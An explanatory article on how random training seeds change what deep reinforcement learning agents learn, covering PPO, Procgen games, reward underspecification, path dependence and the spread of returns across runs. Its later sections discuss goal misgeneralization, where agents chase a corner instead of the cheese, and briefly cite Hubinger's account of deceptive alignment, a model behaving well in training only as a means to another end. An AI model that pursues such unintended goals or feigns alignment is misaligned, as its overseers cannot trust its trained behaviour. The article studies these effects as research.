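# How the random seed changes what deep reinforcement learning agents learn: returns, strategies and goals

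## What a training seed is and what can differ between two runs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the agent's decisions. Training uses random numbers at many points, and a computer generates them with a formula that starts from a single number, the seed. The seed determines the sequence, so reusing it reproduces the same numbers and changing it gives different ones. A run is one complete training, from the untrained network to the finished agent, and the training seed is the number that starts the random generators for that run.

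Researchers usually train several agents with the same recipe (the algorithm, the network, the environment and every other deliberate choice) and change only the training seed. The resulting agents often differ. One may score higher than another, or two may get the same score with different strategies. Two agents may also behave alike until the environment changes and then pursue different goals.

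### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. The policy is the trained rule that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Most algorithms discount later rewards, so that training aims at the largest expected value of

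$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number just under 1. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 500 steps away counts for about 61 per cent of an immediate one.

Training repeats a cycle. The agent plays for a while under its current policy, then the algorithm works out which actions brought more reward than expected and changes the network to make those actions more likely and those that brought less reward less likely. Each update therefore changes the data the agent gathers next, whereas in supervised learning the network learns from a fixed collection of labelled examples. If a chance move takes one agent into the left half of a maze early on, its next update depends on what it found there. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the result a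 cascading effect, in which a small early difference between two agents changes what each of them goes on to see, and so the difference grows.

Most of the experiments with procedurally generated games use proximal policy optimization, or PPO, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It trains two things together. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates, for any state $s$, the return the agent can still expect from there, written $V(s)$. After each step the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic predicted:

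$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive $\delta_t$ means that the step went better than the critic predicted. PPO adds up these differences over the following steps, with shrinking weights, to get the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of the action, and then changes the policy to maximize

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

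Here $\rho_t$ is the probability that the new policy gives to the action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. The clipping keeps each update small. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and an action that had a probability of 0.25 turned out well, raising its probability to 0.30 improves the objective, but raising it further in the same round adds no improvement. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes PPO as stabilizing training by limiting how far one update can move the policy.

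In PPO, the actor learns to optimize the critic's approximation of future reward, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent's goal therefore depends partly on what the critic learns, and the critic also starts from random weights.

### Procgen, and why a level has a seed of its own

An agent that meets the same situations repeatedly can earn a high return without any general skill. On the older benchmark of Atari games, it was therefore unclear whether an agent had learned to play or had memorized a sequence of moves. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Its levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program places walls, enemies and prizes at random within certain rules.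 For comparison, they also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, much as in the Atari games. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but their scores collapsed when the levels came in random order, because they had learned almost nothing that carried over. In *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the release, the same researchers called the early progress an illusion and estimated that an agent needs to train on 500 to 1,000 different levels before it can handle new ones.

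Two of the games, CoinRun and Maze, recur in the work on seeds and goals. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past saws, moving enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. In Maze, the agent is a mouse that must find one piece of cheese in a maze of 3×3 to 25×25 cells. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin or the cheese, and its only input is a 64×64-pixel image.

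A level is one instance of such a game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, in which each level is a fixed function of a number called the level seed. Level seed 17 gives the same platforms and saws every time, and there are $2^{32}$ level seeds, a little over four billion. In Procgen, an experimenter chooses a range of level seeds by setting the lowest one and the number of levels, which together fully specify the set of levels, according to the package's PyPI page, *Procgen Benchmark*. Each training episode uses a level drawn from that set. The Procgen paper recommends training on 200 levels for games on the easy setting and 500 on the hard setting, then testing on the full distribution of levels, nearly all of them new to the agent.

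In this literature, "seed" can refer to a repeat of training or to an environment the agent trains on, and papers do not always distinguish the two. The CoinRun paper, summarizing earlier work, reports that generalization improves with the number of "training seeds", meaning training environments. A reader who confuses the two meanings will also misread the error bars. In one CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues repeated training five times and drew new training levels each time, so the spread between repeats reflects chance differences in both the levels and the network. In another, they gave every run the same 500 levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, let the training seed change both the initial weights and the training levels, then tested every agent on the same 1,000 held-out levels. The shared test levels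 make the agents comparable, but the results cannot be used to determine whether a difference between two agents came from the weights or the training levels.

### What the training seed sets, and what it leaves loose

Nagarajan and colleagues listed the points at which chance enters training. Before training starts, the program fills the network with random weights, so two agents begin with different arbitrary tendencies. The environment may also be random. In Procgen, the rules of motion are deterministic, but the levels the agent gets and their order are random. During play, the policy gives only a probability for each action, and the program draws the actual action at random. During the update, the algorithm splits the experience at random into small portions, called minibatches, and changes the network after each one.

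A training run makes many random draws. With the Procgen settings for easy levels, PPO plays 64 copies of the game in parallel for 256 steps each, sampling 16,384 actions per round. It then goes through this experience three times, in eight minibatches each time, making 24 updates before collecting new experience. A full run of 25 million steps takes about 1,500 rounds.

One training seed can control all of this, but runs with the same seed often still differ because of the hardware. Neural networks usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide a long sum among many cores. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in ordinary computer arithmetic, where $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes to 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes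 to 0.1. Most GPU operations add in a fixed order, but a few add in whatever order the cores finish, which changes from one run to the next.

A second cause affects networks that process images, as the Procgen agents' networks do. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of the common neural-network library PyTorch, explains that the program may time several algorithms for the same image operation and keep the fastest. Noise in the timing can lead it to keep a different one next time, even on the same machine. Users can force deterministic behaviour, which usually makes the program slower, but PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across its own versions or across different machines, even with identical seeds.

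Nagarajan and colleagues measured how much scores can vary because of the GPU alone. They trained five agents on the Atari game Breakout with deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action instead of learning a policy directly, and kept every seed the same across the runs. After 20 million steps, the standard deviation of the agents' scores was 12.4 per cent of their mean. Five further runs with deterministic GPU operations matched exactly from beginning to end, so the GPU must have caused the variation, though five runs of one game give only a rough estimate of its size. A training seed can therefore label a run but doesn't fully specify it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek name their agents by training seed, such as "Agent-439", but someone who trained with seed 439 on other hardware might not get the same agent.

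### Return, strategy and goal

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, are trained with the same recipe but different seeds. Each starts in the bottom left corner of a maze and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which is always in the top right corner during training.

A and B may differ in return. If A finds the cheese in 95 of 100 mazes and B in 70, the difference is visible in their scores.

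Agents A and B may also earn the same return with different strategies. Suppose both find the cheese in 95 mazes out of 100, but when two routes are equally short, A goes up first and B goes right first. Their scores match, so someone has to watch them play to notice the difference.

Suppose agents A and B take the same routes in every training maze and earn the same return. The experimenter then moves the cheese from the corner to the middle, and A goes to the cheese while B walks past it to the empty corner. The agents already had different goals during training, or at least dispositions that amount to different goals once the cheese is no longer in the corner.

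No training score could have revealed this. Let $R$ be the reward the designer had in mind, 10 for reaching the cheese, and let $R'$ be a reward of 10 for reaching the top right corner. In training the cheese is always in that corner, so $R$ and $R'$ are equal at every step of every episode. The algorithm works from observations, actions and rewards, and the rewards are the same under either description, so they cannot push the network towards the cheese rather than the corner. New mazes from the same generator do not help either, because the cheese is in the corner there too.

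Only a test outside the training distribution can separate the two agents. A situation is out-of-distribution if it is of a kind that did not occur in training. A maze with the cheese in the middle is out-of-distribution, but a maze with a new layout is not, since the agent trained on mazes of that kind. Langosco and colleagues call $R$ the intended objective, and they define the behavioural objective as the goal that the agent appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. When they ran this maze experiment, their agents went to the corner.

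The invented maze is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a supervised training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. They compare it to a system with too few equations. For example, $x + y = 10$ has infinitely many solutions, and anyone who reports $x = 3$ has picked it for reasons that are not in the equation. In a trained network, the reason may be something as arbitrary as the random seed, or it may be an inductive bias, a stable preference of the network and the algorithm for one kind of solution, which pushes every run the same way.

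Repeated runs with different seeds can show whether only the reward leaves the goal open or the whole training recipe does. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if a fault came from a mismatch between the training data and the real task, identically trained predictors should all show it, but they found that predictors differing only in their seed failed in different ways. The same reasoning applies to goals. If all of a hundred agents trained with different seeds go to the corner, the reward allowed more than one goal but the recipe consistently produced the same one. If sixty go to the corner and forty to the cheese, the recipe also allowed both goals, and the seed determined which one each agent learned. Experiments with Procgen games have found both patterns. Langosco and colleagues saw the same unintended goals across several training seeds, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a setting in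 which the seed alone could change which object an agent preferred.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn in pretraining to predict the next piece of a text. The text supplies the correct answer at every position, whereas a game like Maze supplies one number at the end of an episode. A reward may therefore leave the learned objective less determined than a prediction target does. If so, agents from different seeds should differ in their goals more than language models from different seeds differ in anything comparable. Whether they do is the main question here. The answer could be no, since both the definition of underspecification and the first large collection of cases come from supervised learning.

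## Why a reward can leave more open than a prediction target

A language model in pretraining learns probabilities for the next piece of text, and an agent in a maze learns probabilities for its next move. The language model's prediction target has one best set of probabilities wherever there is data, whereas many different policies can earn the agent the same reward.

### One best prediction, many best policies

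Prediction training minimizes the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, averaged over the data. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the data, followed 60 times by "left" and 40 times by "right", and let $q$ be the model's probability for "left". The loss on this phrase is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

The loss is 0.693 at $q = 0.5$, 0.984 at $q = 0.9$, and lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.673. Every run on this data therefore has the same target, whatever its seed.

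Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, proved a result of this kind for a model that learns from examples to find paths through a network of nodes. They assume that the model's prediction depends only on the current node and the destination. The best model then reproduces the frequencies in the data. If half of the example paths that pass through node 7 on the way to node 20 continue to node 12, the model gives node 12 a probability of one half. For combinations of current node and destination that never occur in the examples, the best model can give any probabilities. Its outputs are therefore unique only for combinations that occur in the data, and many settings of the weights can produce the same outputs.

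Expected return can leave the choice between routes open. If an agent takes route 1 with probability $p$ and route 2 otherwise, and the routes bring returns $r_1$ and $r_2$, its expected return is $p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$, which is linear in $p$. When one route has a higher return, the best policy always takes it. When the returns are equal, every value of $p$ gives the same expected return, so all are optimal. Such ties are common in a maze with open space. An agent that has to go three squares up and three to the right has 20 shortest routes, and any mixture of them has the maximum expected return.

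A problem can have many optimal policies, but its reward determines only one optimal Q-function, which gives the return to expect after each action if the agent plays optimally from then on (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). In the open space, "up" and "right" have the same value, and every successful run of a value-learning algorithm should learn this. PPO is a policy gradient method, so it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and the reward doesn't determine how to divide probability between equally good actions. Wang and colleagues show that in the path problem, Q-learning with a reward at every step and enough exploration gives all valid next nodes the same score, while a policy gradient gradually concentrates on a few.

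Neither supervised learning nor reinforcement learning determines behaviour on inputs not seen in training. Supervised runs share the same training inputs, but a reinforcement learning agent's inputs depend on how it acts. In a maze, an agent that always goes up first stops visiting the squares along the bottom, and one that always goes right first stops visiting those along the left side. Each gets little training on squares that the other visits often.

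A single prediction target can be a poor one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, continued supervised training on the same example paths steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs of nodes. Policy gradient training raised it, because the model found correct paths that weren't in the examples.

### Two options with the same reward

A choice between two options shows how runs drift apart when the reward is indifferent. Let one adjustable number, $d$, set the probability of option 1:

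$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

At $d = 0$ the options are equally likely, and a positive $d$ favours option 1. Both options bring a reward of 1. A plain policy gradient makes whichever option it drew more likely, in proportion to the reward and to the learning rate $a$. Drawing option 1 changes $d$ by $+2a(1-p)$, and drawing option 2 changes it by $-2ap$. (The 2 is there because each option has its own score, $d$ is the difference between the scores, and every draw raises one score and lowers the other.)

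If the policy itself draws the samples, option 1 comes up with probability $p$, and the expected change in $d$ is

$$p \cdot 2a(1-p) - (1-p) \cdot 2ap = 0$$

If the samples come from a fixed dataset in which each option makes up half, the expected change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2a(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2ap = 2a\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)$$

This is negative when $p$ is above one half and positive when $p$ is below, so the dataset pulls $p$ back toward one half in every run. When a run draws its own samples, nothing pulls $p$ back, and once it has drifted, it is as likely to drift further as to return.

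The update rule is the same in both cases, and only the source of the samples differs. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy gradient loss is identical to the supervised loss on the correct answers the model has just generated.

With $a = 0.5$ and a start at $d = 0$, suppose the policy draws option 1. Then $d$ rises to 0.5 and $p$ from 0.50 to 0.62. A second draw of option 1, which now has a chance of 62 per cent, adds another 0.38 to $d$ and takes $p$ to 0.71. These are the four possible outcomes after two draws:

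| Options drawn | Chance if the policy draws | Chance if the dataset draws | $d$ afterwards | $p$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 1, then 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 2, then 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.88 | 0.29 |

The average of $d$ over all runs is still 0 when samples come from the policy, but 62 per cent of the runs are now at 0.71 or 0.29. For a run at 0.71, the expected change at the next step is 0 if the sample comes from the policy and −0.21 if it comes from the dataset.

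The difference grows with time. At a learning rate of 0.01, a run on the fixed dataset typically keeps $p$ within about 0.025 of one half. A run that learns from its own draws typically has a $p$ of about 0.7 or 0.3 after 10,000 of them.

This drift doesn't trap a run permanently. In a run at $p = 0.99$ with $a = 0.5$, each draw of option 1 adds only 0.01 to $d$, whereas a draw of option 2, which has a one in a hundred chance, subtracts 0.99 and brings $p$ back to 0.97. If the run kept drawing option 1, the chance of option 2 would fall roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ draws. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so option 2 is certain to come up again. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, for any number of options and any constant learning rate, the algorithm never keeps sampling a single option forever. It also proves that the policy eventually settles on the best option if no two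 options have equal average rewards, but leaves the tied case open.

But real training stops long before "eventually". *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated a policy over 300 possible responses. Two groups of 20 responses earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0. The two rewarded groups started with equal probability, but their probabilities moved apart during training, generally faster when the policy drew fewer samples per update. They stayed equal in the limit of unlimited samples.

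Li and colleagues then ran 900 trials, in some of which one rewarded group started smaller than the other. In 92.4 per cent of the trials, one group became so unlikely within 1,000 steps that the policy drew it less than once per update on average. Only 2.6 per cent of these groups rose back above that level in the next 200 steps. More might have recovered given more time, but a run that ended within those 200 steps would usually keep the imbalance.

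Wang and colleagues prove that under a plain policy gradient, the average distance between a model's output distribution and an even spread over the valid options never shrinks, even after the model answers every training question correctly. This fits the expected change of zero, because a random walk moves away from its starting point even though its average position does not change. In their experiment, a small language model ended up producing only one path for each pair of nodes.

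### What a baseline and an entropy bonus change

Most policy gradient methods subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. In PPO, the baseline is the critic's prediction. In the two-option example, a baseline multiplies every step by $1-b$. The expected change is still zero, but the random steps shrink as $b$ approaches the true reward of 1. With $b = 0.8$, each step is a fifth of its former size. With a perfect critic, $b = 1$, so the policy stops changing and keeps whatever preference it has at that point, including any from its initial weights. An imperfect critic allows some drift, and critics are least accurate early in training.

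The baseline matters more when the rewards differ. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. If the baseline is below 0.7, each time the policy draws the second-best option, it becomes more likely to draw that option again, which they call committal behaviour. If the baseline is above 0.7, each draw of that option makes it less likely. They compared a lower and a higher baseline that gave updates exactly the same variance. With the lower one, some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best option, while with the higher one, every run found the best.

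These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each step by the probability of the action, so the steps don't shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Chung and colleagues tested it on a choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1, and found that 5, 14 and 22 per cent of 100 runs ended on the worthless option at three increasing step sizes. They also proved that the policy has a probability above zero of choosing that option forever. In their two-option case, the plain policy gradient eventually reaches the better option, but it can stay near the worse one for a long time.

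*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency with the committal rate, which is how fast the total probability of all other actions vanishes if the policy keeps drawing the same one. In the two-option example, that probability falls as $1/t$, a rate of 1. A higher rate means a more aggressive algorithm. The paper also shows that using the expected return as the baseline can make even the natural policy gradient reach the best policy.

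Chung and colleagues attribute the problem to on-policy sampling, in which the policy being trained also chooses the data. A bad update leads to a worse policy, which gathers worse data for the next update. They prove that the problem disappears if a separate sampling rule selects every action often enough. Their theory covers only single decisions, but they also ran experiments in a simulated building with four rooms and several goals. Agents with low baselines stopped exploring sooner there too, and those with the lowest baseline got stuck on a policy that reached no goal.

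A related effect occurs in reinforcement learning on language models. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), giving successful answers more total weight than failed ones speeds up the loss of variety, because each loss leads to further loss. Giving failures more weight counteracts this, although too much weight on them damages the updates in another way.

An entropy bonus gives the policy a direct reason to keep its options open. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and the bonus adds it to the objective with a coefficient $c$. In the two-option example, it contributes a change of

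$$-2a\,c\,d\,p(1-p)$$

at every step. This has the opposite sign to $d$, so it always pulls towards an even choice. With the bonus, the tie also has a single best solution, at $p = 0.5$, much as the log-loss does on the fixed dataset. The pull is usually weak, though. For the run at $p = 0.71$ with $a = 0.5$, a coefficient of 0.01 gives an expected change of about −0.002, roughly a hundredth of the pull from the fixed dataset.

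A stronger bonus lowers the policy's average reward. If the options give rewards of 1 and 0.9 and $c$ is 0.1, the best policy under the combined objective takes the worse option 27 per cent of the time. After training, the user can switch to always taking the most likely action, which removes the loss in this example.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, proved that in cooperative games where each player sees only part of the situation, a large enough entropy coefficient can remove the dependence on the starting point entirely. In their simplest example, two players pick one of three actions at the same time. They get 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. With a small coefficient, some runs settle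 on the first action and others on the second. Above a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, every run favours the safe third action.

The proof covers only policies stored as a table and trained with the exact gradient. Forkel and colleagues withdrew an earlier extension to noisy, sampled gradients after finding a mistake in it, though they still believe the extension is true. In experiments with neural networks, a high bonus coefficient made separately trained agents far more compatible, for example in the card game Hanabi. In the game Yokai, the runs agreed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

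The form of the bonus also matters. PPO's bonus rewards only the spread of the current decision, while some methods also count the spread of later decisions as part of the return. Forkel and colleagues construct a game in which counting later spread makes committing to one option more attractive. Successful coordination leads to another round with ten equivalent actions, and the spread possible in that round gives agents a reason to coordinate on one particular choice.

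Language model training often uses another restraint, a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original model. Li and colleagues point out that the best policy under this penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the original model. The penalty thus pulls a run back toward those proportions, which may be uneven. Wang and colleagues found that it preserved variety but lowered accuracy somewhat. According to *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), current recipes for training on verifiable answers mostly leave it out.

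### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Just as one reward can allow different policies, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues studied this for reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from data such as an expert's actions. They asked which rewards would remain possible even with unlimited data.

Potential shaping is a well-known case. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with 0 for states that end the episode, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. In the maze, let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps left to the cheese. The agent then gets extra reward for approaching the cheese and loses some for moving away. Over an episode, the discounted extras cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting square. An agent that starts 12 steps from the cheese gains exactly 12 on any route that reaches it, so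 the ranking of routes doesn't change. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies, which includes more than potential shaping.

Some rewards are equivalent only as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose a slippery floor sends the agent left or right with equal probability. Three rewards then have the same expected value: 10 for landing on the left and 0 for the right, 0 for the left and 10 for the right, and 5 for either side. No behaviour on this floor can distinguish them. If the floor changes so that the agent always slides left, the three rewards are worth 10, 0 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on where a move ends, a reward inferred in one environment can take essentially any value wherever the rules of motion have changed.

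Data from an optimal policy also barely constrain the reward in states that the agent never visits, except that leaving the usual path must not become more attractive than staying on it. If the new environment has very different reachable states, the inferred reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. These results identify which goals fit the behaviour, but don't predict which of them a trained network will pursue.

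This limits what the two-option example can explain. Route 1 and route 2 are different actions, so chance can favour one of them in training. An agent that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner take the same actions in every training maze, so random draws cannot favour either goal directly. The same problem occurs in supervised learning. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. Both colour and form predict the label perfectly, so the log-loss does not favour either one.

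The uniqueness argument therefore shows that a reward leaves more open than a prediction target within the training distribution, but not that it leaves the goal more open. That requires a further step, in which chance differences early in training change what the agent sees, and this experience changes which features the network learns to use.

### High and low path dependence

The question of whether early accidents have such lasting effects applies to neural network training in general. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay by Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger, defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training. When path dependence is high, what a network learns first affects what it learns later, and different runs can reach different solutions. When it is low, similar runs converge on the same solution whatever happened early on, so the data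 and the network's inductive biases are enough to predict the outcome.

Hubinger's talk gives evidence for both high and low path dependence. He uses the two pictures to ask how likely deceptive alignment is, where a model behaves well in training only as a means to some other end. For high path dependence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized quite differently after further training on the same data. He says the effect is especially common in reinforcement learning, where the same setup sometimes succeeds and sometimes learns almost nothing. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which a network that has long failed to generalize on an arithmetic task suddenly finds the exact algorithm. He also cites work suggesting that gradient descent finds a given network about as often as random sampling would if one kept only the samples that fit the data. He leans slightly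 towards low path dependence and describes the two pictures as ends of a continuum.

Hebbar and Hubinger do not commit to either high or low path dependence. They propose that an early feature can remove the pressure to learn a competing one, which would favour high path dependence, or that a better solution found late in training can replace earlier ones, which would favour low path dependence. One experiment they suggest uses an agent that learns the wrong goal in half of its runs. If a researcher can pause training midway and predict which goal the agent will have, the early part of the run influenced which goal it learned.

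In the comments on the essay, one reader pointed out that language models of many sizes form induction heads, small circuits that help a model continue repeated patterns, at around the same stage of training, which counts against path dependence. Another argued that the degree of path dependence probably varies between training processes, and gave reinforcement learning as a clear case of high path dependence. That reader added that low path dependence is hard to establish because it requires showing that two models agree on nearly every input.

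Supervised training also shows these effects. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity faded quickly as training continued. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that two updates can have different results depending on their order, and that researchers have no agreed test for separating the causes. Reinforcement learning adds the cascading effect that Nagarajan and colleagues described, which is a reason to expect greater path dependence, but experiments are needed to measure the difference.

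### Near ties and shared biases

Exact ties are rare in practice, which weakens the argument from the two-option example. Discounting alone breaks many of them. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a reward of 10, a route of 40 steps has a discounted return of 9.61 and a route of 42 steps has one of 9.59. If option 1 gives a reward of 1 and option 2 gives $1 - \Delta$, the expected change in $d$ rises from zero to $2a\Delta p(1-p)$, which favours option 1 in every run.

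A small gap may still take a long time to show. The two routes differ by about 0.2 per cent, so $\Delta = 0.002$. At a learning rate of 0.01 and with $p$ near one half, the gap adds about 0.00001 to $d$ per draw, while random sampling moves $d$ by about 0.01 in either direction. The gap therefore needs roughly a million draws to outweigh the noise. But if the baseline $b$ equals the policy's true average reward, every draw moves $d$ the same way, because drawing the better option makes it more likely and drawing the worse one makes it less likely. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how accurate the critic is. To separate the two maze routes reliably, the critic must predict a return of about 9.6 with an error no larger than about 0.02.

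The objection is weaker for goals. The cheese is always in the corner in training, so a better critic cannot separate the two goals. The designer can separate them by moving the cheese during training. Hubinger makes this point about CoinRun, where agents learned to run to the right-hand end because the coin was always there. He expects that training environments with enough variety will remove such confusions.

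Runs may also agree because they share a bias. In Hubinger's example of the coloured shapes, the network consistently learns colour, although nothing in the labels favours it. Large networks may share such preferences more strongly. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that late in training, predictions from different seeds became similar again faster in larger language models.

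In the two-option example, a shared bias means that every run starts at the same nonzero $d$. Suppose they all start at $d = 3$, where $p$ is 0.95. After 10,000 draws at a learning rate of 0.01, most runs still have $p$ between 0.93 and 0.97, because the random steps are small when $p$ is close to 1. The seeds agree closely even though the reward favors neither option, because the reward does not remove the preference they started with. A fixed dataset with equal halves would pull all the runs back to 0.5.

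*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* reports a pattern of this kind in language models trained on small artificial worlds. Reinforcement learning runs that started from the same pretrained model gave similar results across seeds, while runs from different pretrained models gave very different results. The main measure was a slope that rises above 1 when training sharpens the model's beliefs. In one of the worlds, this slope varied by at most 0.26 between seeds of one pretrained model but ranged from 1.09 to 2.04 between models. Procgen agents start from random weights instead of a shared pretrained model, so any agreement between their seeds has to come from the network's design, the algorithm and the levels.

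## How far returns spread across seeds, and why

Agents trained with different seeds can differ in return, strategy and goal, and return is the easiest of these to measure. Since 2017, researchers have trained thousands of agents that differ only in their seed to measure how far returns spread, and a few have looked for the causes.

### One algorithm compared with itself

In 2017, researchers commonly trained an algorithm five times or fewer and reported the average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested whether such averages can be trusted. They ran trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also limits the size of each update, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for running forward. They changed only the seed between runs, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each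 group.

The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread within each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. If the test's assumptions hold, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 600 comparisons.

But ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a single split can't show how often such gaps occur. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated the frequency for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose critic scores actions and whose actor learns to choose high-scoring ones. From 42 runs on HalfCheetah, they repeatedly drew two random groups and tested for a difference. All the runs came from the same algorithm, so any difference the tests found was a false alarm. At the usual threshold, this should happen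 in 5 per cent of comparisons. With five runs per group, the rate was somewhat higher for the t-test and about 10 per cent for the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs. A gap like the one in Henderson and colleagues' experiment is therefore unusual, but smaller false differences are fairly common.

Colas and colleagues give an example of a false alarm. They ran the same DDPG code under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five seeds each. Comparing the two gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points.

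Henderson and colleagues also found that the spread depends on the algorithm and the robot. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, their 95 per cent interval for the average return was 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO and 607 to 2,370 for DDPG. Three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, so a comparison of seeds is only meaningful within one implementation.

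### How many seeds a comparison needs

Colas and colleagues explain how to choose the number of runs with a power analysis, which estimates how likely a test is to detect a difference that really exists. They compare two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One explores by adding noise to its actions and the other by adding noise to its network's weights. Five pilot runs of each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Suppose the true difference is the 1,382 points seen in the pilot. The test statistic is

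$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N + s_2^2/N}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average return of each version, $s$ its standard deviation and $N$ the number of runs of each. With $N = 5$, the denominator is 745, so $t$ should come out around 1.85. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs a $t$ of at least about 1.88. The result is therefore about as likely to fall short as to pass, and the exact chance of missing the difference is 51 per cent.

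With $N = 10$, the denominator falls to 527, the expected $t$ rises to 2.62 and the required value drops to about 1.74, so the chance of missing the difference is 19 per cent. When Colas and colleagues ran ten seeds of each version, they got averages of 3,690 and 5,323 and a p-value of 0.0037.

The calculation relies on the standard deviations from the pilot, and small pilots tend to underestimate them. If 17 runs were needed, a standard deviation 40 per cent too low would make 7 seem enough. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

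Later studies disagree about how many runs are enough, partly because they set different targets. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, measured how the 95 per cent interval around an average score narrows as seeds are added. The interval was about ±90 per cent of the average with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. The paper concludes that using more than five seeds adds little on most of its tasks. An interval of ±22 per cent is narrow enough to detect an algorithm that doubles the score, but too wide to confirm a 10 per cent improvement.

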